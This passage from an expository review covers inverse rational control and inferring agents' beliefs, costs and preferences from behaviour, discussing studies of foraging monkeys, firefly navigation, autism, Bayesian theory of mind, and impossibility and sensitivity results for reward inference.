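| Parameter | Animal's value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that food appears, box 1 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| Chance that food appears, box 2 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
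| Chance that food disappears, box 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Chance that food disappears, box 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Reward for resting | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Cost of a step of walking | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Cost of pressing the button | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The estimates overstate the animal's optimism about food, and they overstate its reluctance to press the button by nearly 50%. Wu and colleagues attribute these errors to limited data and expect more data to shrink them. That is probably right, but the two errors also have offsetting effects on behaviour, which makes them hard to detect. *Inverse Rational Control* describes the same kind of compensation between food rates and the cost of pressing the button.

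Suppose the animal stays at box 1 and wants the highest average reward per step. If it presses every n steps, that average is its belief after n steps minus the cost of a press, all divided by n. With its real parameters, it does best by pressing every 10 steps. With the estimated food rates and the real cost, it would do best by pressing every 8. Raising the cost to 0.38 makes the best interval 10 steps again, so an animal that overestimates the food rates and has a higher pressing cost presses exactly as often as one that knows the rates and has a lower cost.

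Doubling the helpings would not tell these two animals apart, since both would then press every 6 steps. A better experiment would take the guesswork away by showing the animal a small portion worth 0.34. The animal with a cost of 0.30 gains by pressing for it, and the one with a cost of 0.38 doesn't. (The full task is more informative than this example, because walking and resting also depend on what the animal expects.)

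### Looking for the beliefs in neural activity

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) uses the inferred beliefs to interpret neural activity. A neuroscientist who knows what an animal believed at each moment can look for activity that tracks the belief. But other quantities may rise and fall with the belief. For instance, the time since the last press grows as food becomes more likely, so activity that tracked only that time would look like a belief about food.

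The researchers therefore also compare how the modelled thoughts and the brain's representation of them change over time. They gain confidence if the two change in parallel, as Pitkow explains in Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*. In the foraging task, a red light should immediately raise a signal that represents the belief, but not one that only tracks time.

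*Rational thoughts in neural codes* takes both its behaviour and its "neural" data from simulated agents, not animals. In a summary of a talk on the work, Pitkow describes training an artificial neural network on a more general version of the foraging task, inferring its beliefs from its behaviour, and recovering the properties of the network that implemented them. This shows that the analysis can work on a system in which every unit can be inspected. A real brain is harder to analyse because nobody knows in what form it would store a belief. In the interview, Pitkow says the possibilities could include probabilities, log probabilities and random samples.

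*Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* provides related evidence from real monkeys. Researchers recorded wirelessly from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex as they moved freely between sources of reward. A compressed summary of the recorded activity predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true task variables did. The monkeys seem to have acted on their own version of the situation, although the researchers found that version by compressing neural data rather than by fitting a rational agent to behaviour.

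### Catching fireflies

The two-box method works with a short list of actions and a grid of beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, by Minhae Kwon and colleagues (2020), extends it to an agent that steers smoothly through space and whose observations the researcher cannot see.

The test uses a task that neuroscientists give to monkeys and people, described in *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*. A target, the "firefly", appears briefly on the ground of a virtual world, and the player steers with a joystick to where it was and stops there. The world has no landmarks, so players can work out where they are only by adding up their own movements, which they judge from the way the texture of the ground streams past (optic flow).

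The player's belief here is a bell-shaped distribution over positions. An extended Kalman filter updates it by predicting the next position, then correcting that prediction with what the player sees. The filter treats curved relationships as straight over short distances. The parameters θ include how strongly the player thinks the joystick acts, how noisy the player's movements and vision are, and the costs and rewards.

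Finding the best policy for one θ takes a long training run, and the observer may need to try thousands. Kwon and colleagues avoid a separate run for each θ by training a single policy network that takes both θ and the belief as inputs. Each practice episode uses a new random θ, so the network learns how every agent in the family should act. A second network, which also receives θ, learns to estimate the values of actions and guides the training.

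The next difficulty is that the observer can't see what the player saw. For a trial guess at θ, the observer draws 50 possible histories of noisy observations, each consistent with the recorded path and actions, and runs the Kalman filter on each to get a history of beliefs. The new estimate of θ is the one that maximises

Σ_l Σ_t [log O(oₜ⁽ˡ⁾ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ⁽ˡ⁾; θ)]

where l numbers the sampled histories. In words, a good θ makes the imagined observations likely in the places where the player really was, and makes the player's actions likely given the beliefs that follow from those observations. The policy network can report how its output changes when θ changes, so the observer can improve θ by gradient ascent, taking small steps uphill, and then draw new histories.

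In this formula, the same θ describes both how noisy the player's vision is and how noisy she thinks it is. Everything inferred with the formula therefore assumes that she knows how noisy her vision is, although she may be wrong about the joystick. The two-box method doesn't make this assumption, because the uncertainty there comes from the lights, which the animal can misjudge.

With 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 time points each, the estimates closely matched a simulated player's parameters. The error in the two parameters that describe the joystick's effect was only a few per cent after ten trajectories, and it shrank roughly as the inverse square root of the number of trajectories. Collecting 500 trajectories is realistic because players repeat the task hundreds of times.

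Kwon and colleagues didn't compare their method with any other, saying that none existed for continuous states and actions. The paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, liked the idea of the shared network but wanted more evidence. One called the recovery of known parameters from synthetic data a necessary first step but not sufficient, and was surprised that the researchers hadn't compared their method's predictions on held-back data with those of a simpler model of belief updating from earlier work. This reviewer later accepted that recovering the simpler model in simulation would be more of a sanity check. Another reviewer considered the paper borderline without at least one real dataset.

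### Real monkeys and real people

In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) later applied the method to real data from monkeys. The fitted models suggest that the monkeys value targets straight ahead more than targets to the side, and that when the controls behave unexpectedly, they change how much they rely on what they see.

The preference for straight-ahead targets needs a second source of evidence, because a monkey that found turning tiring, or doubted its ability to turn accurately, would also do better with targets in front of it. The model includes action costs and noise as well as rewards, so it can in principle distinguish these explanations, but only to the extent that the data constrain each parameter separately.

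In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) fitted the model to 14 people with autism and 25 without. The people with autism took more sharply curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. According to the fitted models, they underestimated how fast the joystick turned them and were less bothered by the effort of moving it.

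Either difference could change how a path curves. Someone who believes the joystick turns her at 60 degrees per second when it really turns her at 90 will turn too far until she corrects herself using the optic flow. Someone who turns the joystick freely because it takes her little effort may also make sharper turns.

Chen and colleagues found only subtle differences between the groups on any single parameter, small compared with the uncertainty about each person's value. They could separate the groups more clearly by accounting for correlations between the errors in different parameters and using a linear classifier to find the combination of parameters that best distinguished the groups. The believed effect of the joystick on turning contributed most to that combination.

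This is a sensible way to handle parameters that trade off, but a search for the best combination will always find some separation between the groups. The researchers compare the contributions of eight parameters. Even if none of the eight had any real connection with autism, the best linear combination would put the averages of groups of 14 and 25 people about one standard deviation apart, assuming bell-shaped data. The researchers could rule this out by choosing the combination using some of the participants and applying it to the rest, but the study reports no such check.

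Both studies report that their fitted models reproduce the behaviour, but neither reports how well the models predict trials left out of the fit. This is weaker evidence than Golub and colleagues had for their monkeys. The optic flow study suggests a harder test, because its researchers sometimes changed how strongly the joystick acted. An observer could fit a player's parameters to trials before the change, then predict where she will stop on the first trial after it. If she believes the joystick still works as before, and underuses the optic flow by the fitted amount, she should miss by a predictable distance.

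*An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* uses this kind of design in a simpler task. Eight people guided a cursor to a target, first with linear dynamics, then with nonlinear dynamics, then with nonlinear dynamics and added noise. The researchers inferred how each person traded effort against reward in the linear setting, and used those costs to predict that person's behaviour in the other two. If the inferred costs reflected some quirk of the linear setting, there would be no reason to expect them to predict behaviour in the others.

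### Theory of mind

Psychologists have used the same mathematics to model how ordinary people read each other's beliefs and desires. Bayesian theory of mind, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out in 2011, assumes that an onlooker imagines how a roughly rational person would act under each combination of belief and desire, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the actual beliefs and desires from what the person did.

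Suppose Ann has biscuits on her desk, and there may be cake in the kitchen. An onlooker thinks she is equally likely to prefer either, and equally likely to believe that there is cake or that there isn't. If she prefers cake and expects to find it, she will go to the kitchen 90% of the time. Otherwise she will go 10% of the time. When she gets up and goes, the probability that she both wants cake and expects it rises from 25% to

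0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 75%

The onlooker has learned something about both what Ann believes and what she wants from one short walk. This was possible because the onlooker started with definite probabilities for both and a definite idea of how Ann would act in each case.

*Inverse Rational Control* describes its method as close to this tradition but lists several differences. In a 2017 paper by Baker and colleagues, the hidden facts stay fixed until the person sees them, like the cake. In the inverse rational control task, food in the boxes comes and goes, so the animal's belief has to change even when it sees nothing. The 2017 work also finds the best explanation by trying every point on a grid of possibilities, which quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. *Inverse Rational Control* describes the 2017 work as learning only rewards, which slightly understates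 it, because that work also infers beliefs about the current state of the world, such as Ann's belief about the cake. Inverse rational control also tries to infer the agent's beliefs about how often cakes appear.

The evidence for Bayesian theory of mind also shows how well models match human judgements about an agent, not whether those judgements are correct. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* notes that such models can closely match the way observers infer other people's beliefs, preferences and costs. If Ann went to the kitchen for a glass of water and onlookers all inferred another reason, a model that matched them would be wrong too.

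### Poor eyesight or a tired hand

"Inverse optimal control" has two meanings in this literature. The papers on inverse rational control use it to mean inferring an agent's internal model when the reward is known. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) uses it to mean inferring the costs that a person's movements minimise.

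Schultheis and colleagues include in their model a well-known feature of human movement, that stronger commands to the muscles produce more random error. They also allow for an observer who sees only part of the state of the world, for example the position of a hand but not the forces on it. The observer has to estimate both the state and the person's beliefs about it. Because the random error grows with the command, the exact probabilities are too hard to calculate, so they derive an approximation.

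*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies a simpler model, with linear dynamics and noise of constant size, to experiments in which people respond continuously instead of answering a question after each trial. In a typical task, a person follows a moving dot with a finger. She may follow it poorly because she can't see it clearly or because moving takes effort, and researchers who leave effort out of the analysis will attribute all of her error to her eyesight. Including both raises the question of whether researchers can distinguish their effects in the data.

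Suppose at each step she moves her estimate of the dot's position a fraction K of the way towards where she sees it, then moves her finger a fraction L of the way towards that estimate. If her vision is noisy, she should use a small K. If moving takes a lot of effort, she should use a small L. The dot jumps 10 cm to the right and stays there.

| | Distance covered after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
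|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vision, easy movement (K = 0.5, L = 0.8) | 4.0 cm | 6.8 cm | 8.4 cm |
| Clear vision, costly movement (K = 0.8, L = 0.5) | 4.0 cm | 6.8 cm | 8.4 cm |

The two rows stay equal at every later step, because swapping K and L doesn't change her average path. But her finger also wobbles when she misreads the dot's position, and the observer can use the size of this wobble to choose between the rows. If the dot wanders at random, a K of 0.5 suits visual noise about two and a half times as large as the noise that a K of 0.8 suits, so the woman with noisy vision wobbles about two and a half times as much.

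This works only if she knows how good her eyes are. A third woman might see clearly and move easily but trust her vision too little, so that her K is 0.5. She would take the same path as the others and wobble exactly as much as the woman with clear vision and costly movement. An observer who assumes that she judges her own eyesight correctly would therefore conclude that she finds moving tiring. Kwon and colleagues make the same assumption in the firefly task, so the costs they infer could partly reflect unwarranted distrust of the senses.

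An experimenter could settle the question by nudging her finger instead of moving the dot. If she can feel where her finger is, she will undo 80% of the nudge at the next step when movement is easy and 50% when it is hard, however well she sees the dot. Random errors in real movements may act as small nudges of this kind, which is one reason to model those errors carefully.

### The best match in the family

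In the interview, Pitkow describes the method as taking a family of artificial agents, each optimal for a different world, and finding which one best matches the animal. The researchers then say that the animal assumes its world works like the one that agent is optimal for. But some agent in the family will always match best, even if the animal makes no such assumption.

An animal that presses the button every tenth step out of habit would fit the foraging model quite well. The observer would infer a food rate, a penalty for pressing, and a belief that climbs to about 63% before each press. The observer could detect the habit by using lights, since an animal that acts on beliefs should press sooner after seeing red. Even if the model fits poorly, the observer may miss the problem, because a higher softmax temperature can account for unexplained behaviour as randomness.

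The choice of family also limits which false beliefs the observer can find. *Inverse Rational Control* gives the example of an animal that superstitiously believes food in one box is connected with food in the other. The method could detect this belief if the family included agents that hold it. Otherwise, the observer would have to attribute the resulting behaviour to something else, such as an odd food rate or a dislike of walking.

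Pitkow says that agents can't be assumed to behave rationally, though researchers often assume it anyway. He thinks that behaviour which looks irrational in a laboratory may make sense in the wild, or may be the best that an animal can do with very few neurons. Even if the brain is "a big bag of tricks", he says, one could still ask why it has those tricks. Looking for assumptions that make behaviour rational is a good research strategy, but it makes rationality hard to refute, because an unexplained action can always count as a sign that the right assumptions haven't been found yet.

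Researchers can test the more limited claim that an animal updates a belief at all, without fitting its costs. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a task in which only one of two sites can give a reward at any time, and the rewarding site changes at random. An attempt at the right site sometimes fails, but an attempt at the wrong one never succeeds. A success therefore proves that the site is the right one, regardless of how many successes came before it. An animal that infers the hidden state should give up on a site just as quickly after ten successes as after one, whereas an animal that grows attached to places where it has been rewarded should take longer after ten.

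*Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* (2026) applies similar experimental control to real foraging. The researchers worked with macaques and separately varied how the chance of reward depends on time and how reliable the sensory cues are. They conclude that the animals' foraging depends jointly on time, uncertainty and the cost of acting, and not on reward rates alone. Varying the two factors separately helps test models fitted by inverse rational control. Making a light less reliable should change how much the animal relies on it but not how tiring the button is to press, so it would be a sign of misspecification if the fitted cost of pressing changed with the light's reliability.

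Researchers can also check an inferred motive against one known from another source. Fitch and Kvam (2026), in *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, trained neural networks to recognise what a player was trying to do in a continuous control task. Networks given the fitted parameters of a movement model recognised the player's intent better than people did. Adding summary statistics of the behaviour improved their performance further, which suggests that the movement model missed something about the players.

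Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, infer small models of the decision process directly from recorded paths, without using a family of optimal agents or making assumptions about the environment. Such a model could describe the animal that presses every tenth step without attributing any belief about food to it. The same model would also describe an animal that does have such a belief, so we can't tell from the model alone whether showing the animal the true food rates would change its behaviour.

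## When the agent's rationality is unknown

An animal that presses a button every tenth step may be acting on a belief about food or out of habit. Nearly every method described so far assumes in advance which kind of planner the agent has. Rawat and Rust point out that even when the planner is known, the policy alone doesn't determine the agent's reward, discount factor and beliefs. Mindermann and Armstrong ask what an observer can infer when the planner is unknown too, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

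### Planner–reward pairs

Mindermann and Armstrong let the planner p be any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data can't help. They also assume the agent always takes the same action in a given state.

Every reward function is then compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: for any R, choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build:

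- **A maximiser.** Let R_π(s, a) be 1 if a is the action the agent takes in state s, and 0 otherwise. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward does exactly what the agent does.
- **A minimiser.** Give the agent the reward −R_π and a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- **An agent with no reward.** Set the reward to 0 everywhere and use the planner that always returns π.

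Suppose the walker by the stream always takes the stones. An agent that maximises reward would do this if the stones gave 1 and the bridge gave 0, and an agent that minimises reward would do the same if the stones gave −1 and the bridge gave 0.

The same reversal works when her choices vary. If the hut is worth 2 to her and she believes she has a 0.5 chance of reaching it, she takes the stones 73.1% of the time at temperature 1. She also takes them 73.1% of the time if the hut is worth −2 to her and she favours the lower-valued action according to the same formula with its sign reversed.

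If a prize in the hut makes her take the stones more often, she may like the prize and seek out what she likes, or she may dislike it and seek out what she dislikes. Earlier experiments could separate rival explanations of her behaviour, but no experiment can separate these two, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged in every environment. A helper still has to choose between them, since it has reason to repair the stones if she likes the prize and to fence them off if she dislikes it.

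Mindermann and Armstrong also apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever a helper does, some compatible reward makes its regret (the value it loses by not acting optimally) at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose a helper must send the walker to one of two places, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst possible regret is 2. The helper can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee less without further assumptions.

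### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Nobody seriously thinks the walker seeks out what she hates, and one way to justify ignoring the idea is Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, and this takes only one short instruction. So no compatible pair can have a much shorter program than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs above consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the shortest possible, provided the programming language can express those lines briefly.

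The remaining premise is that the true pair is much longer than the agent with no reward. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour has 1,000,000 bits, the extra lines bring the agent with no reward to 1,000,100 bits, and the true pair has 1,001,000 bits. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit then makes the true pair 2⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than the agent with no reward.

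Mindermann and Armstrong offer this premise as a conjecture and argue for it informally. The true pair has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's rationality would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine which ones are.

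The reversed pair does not depend on this conjecture, because reversing both parts of the true pair adds only two minus signs. Even with those signs, the true pair needn't be the shorter of the two, because a program that minimises a cost is as natural as one that maximises a reward.

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers other measures of simplicity. Counting running time doesn't exclude the agent with no reward, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a mixture that uses one pair in some states and another pair in others can still satisfy the requirement.

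Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply. These concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Objections to the argument

One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer called the assumption about the true pair's complexity strong and said the submitted draft didn't justify it, but later found the reply convincing. The same reviewer thought the regret result added little to Everitt's. Another objected to strong claims about human behaviour made without any human data.

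The complexity conjecture could also be false. A person's behaviour covers a vast number of situations, and her brain produces all of it from something more compact. If the shortest program for her behaviour applies her real planner to her real reward, then each of the three artificial pairs must contain that program plus some extra lines, so the true pair is simpler than all three. The arguments about bias show that the true pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. The conjecture therefore seems to me quite open. Even if it is false, the reversed pair remains a problem, because its complexity would still be within a few bits of the true pair's.

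It may also be a mistake to look for the simplest planner and reward, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might consist of dozens of habits, drives and rules of thumb that don't divide cleanly into the two. Somebody would then have to decide which of these a helper should serve and which it should correct. This makes the formal split between planner and reward look artificial, but it supports the conclusion that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to determine what a person wants.

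In practice, every observer restricts the planners they consider. Requiring softmax choice with a positive temperature excludes the reward minimiser and any agent with no reward that still prefers some actions to others. With known dynamics, behaviour then determines the reward up to shaping, as before. This is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's argument, since restricting the class of planners is itself a normative assumption. Data can sometimes refute such a class, for example when no reward combined with a planner from the class fits the agent's behaviour across several environments. But a good fit doesn't show that the agent's planner belongs to the class.

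An observer might also look inside the agent. In an appendix example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding, with a hand that almost certainly wins. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want Bob to win and believe, from his confident manner, that he has the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest. If she had a brain, scientists would first have to work out what its "variables" stand for.

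### False beliefs as part of the planner

Alice maximises her reward perfectly on both readings. Her two possible rewards are exact opposites, but each explains the same call when paired with a different belief about Bob's hand. Mindermann and Armstrong's planner takes only a reward as input, so any false beliefs about the dynamics are part of the planner, along with the agent's habits and shortsightedness. Their theorem therefore implies that behaviour alone can't identify an internal dynamics model either. An observer who wants to recover B must first specify the rest of the planner.

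Even knowing the reward is not enough to identify the agent's internal model. The corridor user with the swapped buttons favours whichever button takes her away from the goal. A user who understood the buttons but tried to collect as little reward as possible would do the same, because each press lowers her total by 1 until she reaches the goal. Moving the goal ruled out the possibility that the user simply prefers the left button, but it can't rule out that she is trying to minimise her reward.

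A less outlandish alternative is that the walker knows the stones hold 80% of the time, but treats an 80% chance as if it were 50% when she chooses. If the hut is worth 2 to her, she takes the stones 73.1% of the time, and an observer who assumes ordinary softmax choice will conclude that she believes the chance is 50%. Watching her cross could not reveal this error, but asking her for the odds could.

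### Inferring temptation and false beliefs together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for specific kinds of irrationality. Their agent uses softmax choice, but it may have false beliefs about the state of the world, such as whether a restaurant is open, and may discount the future hyperbolically. A reward d steps away is then worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Under hyperbolic discounting, preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer.

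Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 11, and k is 1 per minute. One doughnut shop is 4 minutes away. A second is 5 minutes away, on the 7-minute walk to the café. At the start, the nearest doughnut is worth 6/5 = 1.2 to her and the café is worth 11/8 = 1.375, so she sets off for the café. When she is a minute from the second doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6/2 = 3 and the café, now 3 minutes away, is worth 11/4 = 2.75, so she eats a doughnut at the more distant shop.

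Evans and colleagues call an agent "naive" if it does not foresee this change of mind and "sophisticated" if it does. A sophisticated agent might take an 8-minute back street to the café, which avoids the temptation and is still worth 11/9 = 1.22 at the start.

The observer considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent, and uses Bayes' rule to find how probable each is given the path. If Alice is naive and the other numbers in the example are right, her path implies that the café is worth between 9.6 and 18 to her. She would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop if the café were worth less, and walked past the second one if it were worth more, because even at the second shop's door she would have preferred the café 2 minutes further on to a doughnut worth its full 6. Alternatively, she may not have known that the nearer shop was open. Likewise, someone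 who takes the back street may be avoiding temptation or heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with human judgements of the same paths. When 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the café before, they rated explanations based on temptation highest. Another 71 people had no such information and wrote their own explanations. Their three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same as the model's, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both cases.

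In the last experiment, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. The paper reports a 95% interval of 7 percentage points either way, which includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the interval should be about 14 points either way. These results show that people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, but are only weak evidence that people reason as the model does.

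According to Mindermann and Armstrong, agreement with human judges shows that the model shares some of the judges' normative assumptions. That is useful in a system meant to understand people, but, as with Bayesian theory of mind, agreement doesn't show that the inferences were correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

### Learning the planner from data

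Evans and colleagues had to choose in advance which biases to allow. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, instead train a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner. The network takes a map and a reward function, and its layers approximate the Bellman calculation. Once the network has learned how the demonstrator plans, the observer can adjust a candidate reward until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

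To get round the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and add one of two further assumptions:

1. The observer knows the reward in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the observer then holds it fixed while inferring the other rewards.
2. The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network starts by learning to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the observer then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

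They show only that neither approach obviously fails, not that either identifies the reward.

They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in 14-by-14 grids. Some were shortsighted or discounted hyperbolically. Others had false internal models of the dynamics: the "overconfident" demonstrator overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and the "underconfident" one underestimated it. Each kind came in a noisy and a noise-free version. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that an agent would collect by optimally pursuing the inferred reward. All four methods used the same kind of network to make the comparison fair.

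| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed softmax | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |

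The averages overstate the benefit of learning the planner. Assuming an optimal demonstrator worked better than assuming a softmax one for every noise-free demonstrator, and worse for every noisy one. An observer who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy could therefore have picked the better assumption each time and averaged 85.7%. When the demonstrator had a false internal model, learning the planner gained at most about two percentage points over the better assumption, and sometimes did worse.

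Shah and colleagues think that the network's approximate planning hurt its results more than learning the biases helped them. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact soft planner recovered a reward worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. But the exact planner reached only 8.7% with two of the noisy demonstrators and averaged 71.9% overall, so exact planning didn't make up for wrong assumptions about noise.

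When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start and adjusted the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the resulting rewards were worth only 2.6% of the maximum on average. Yet when they moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this version predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. It had apparently learned to reproduce the behaviour without learning the rewards behind it, which is the failure that the theorem allows. An observer who chose between the two versions by their predictions would have chosen the wrong one.

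### How much a small error in the human model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters in practice whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan study this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

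The paper's worst-case result applies when actions are continuous, such as a throttle setting. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model of human behaviour, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose policy is arbitrarily close to that model, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

The construction changes the policy only at the recorded actions. Suppose the assumed model spreads a pilot's throttle settings evenly between 0 and 1. Multiplying the probability density by 100 in an interval 0.0001 wide moves only about 1% of the probability, but it makes a recorded setting in that interval 100 times as likely. The policy of a pilot who wants the right-hand landing pad could have such a spike at the setting that the assumed model associates with the left-hand pad. Hong and colleagues think real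 biases are unlikely to line up with the data in this way.

They get a reassuring result by assuming that the policies are strongly log-concave. As the reward parameter varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must then curve downwards at a rate of at least some positive c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this condition,

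expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies

where the average is over the states the person visits. The walker satisfies the condition if the hut is worth between 0 and 2. She believes her chance of crossing is 0.5, the observer assumes 0.8, and the hut is really worth 2. The divergence is 0.032 and c is 0.049, so the squared error can be at most 1.3. The observer infers 1.25, for an actual squared error of 0.56.

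Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a false internal dynamics model can cause. The bound is 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between the transition probabilities the person believes and those the observer assumes, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. The divergence therefore disappears as the observer's model of the person's beliefs approaches the truth, but the bound is very loose in practice. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 80,000.

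These guarantees assume that the correct human model would identify a unique reward, so they do not cover the ambiguity behind Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem or the shaping terms that produce Skalse and Abate's worst cases. Hong and colleagues mention simple navigation problems that violate log-concavity, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound there could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without noticing.

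They also tested their conclusion with ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then gradually changed the observer's model of the player from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the model got closer to the imitation.

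This is encouraging, but the reward was a single number, and the players' policy was itself a fitted model. The improvements to the observer's model also came from mixing in more of the correct model. In practice, the correct model of a human is rarely available, and correcting one bias while leaving another could make the inferred reward worse.

A known bias can even make an agent's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gives the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better, so an observer who knows she is an optimist learns more from her behaviour than from the rational person's.

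### Agents that are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. It points out that softmax rationality is a strange model of limited ability, because an agent would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly to make errors in exactly the softmax proportions.

The paper assumes instead that the agent is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can then infer only which action the agent prefers in each state. Suppose a walker who is learning about the stream takes the bridge on 100 of her first 10,000 trips and the stones on the rest. Under softmax choice at temperature 1, the stones would have to be worth 4.6 more to her than the bridge. But a no-regret learner could take the bridge that rarely whether the stones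 were better by 0.1 or by 10. The observer can infer that she prefers the stones, and therefore that the hut is worth more than 0 to her, but not how much more.

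## Recovering world models and rewards from artificial agents

An observer can give an artificial agent thousands of goals, reset it after each one, and inspect the numbers its network computes. Nobody can do all of this with a monkey or a tennis player. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how much an observer can learn about the dynamics just by choosing the agent's goals and watching its behaviour.

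### Two bets on the same transition

Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability 0.3, and the observer doesn't know this number. The observer gives the agent a task that it can complete in either of two ways:

- Start with action a. Then go to s and take action a there, ten times in all, and reach s′ at most k times.
- Start with a different action, b. Then make the same ten attempts, and reach s′ more than k times.

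The agent's first action commits it to one of these bets, so the observer needs to see only that action. With no time limit, the agent can always return to s between attempts, so its chance of winning each bet depends only on the transition probability and k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | More than k |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | More than k |
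| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | More than k |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | At most k |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | At most k |

An optimal agent switches bets at k = 3, the median number of successes, which is close to ten times the transition probability. From this switch, the observer can conclude that the probability lies between 0.259 and 0.355. With 100 attempts instead of ten, this range would be about 0.01 wide. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the full dynamics.

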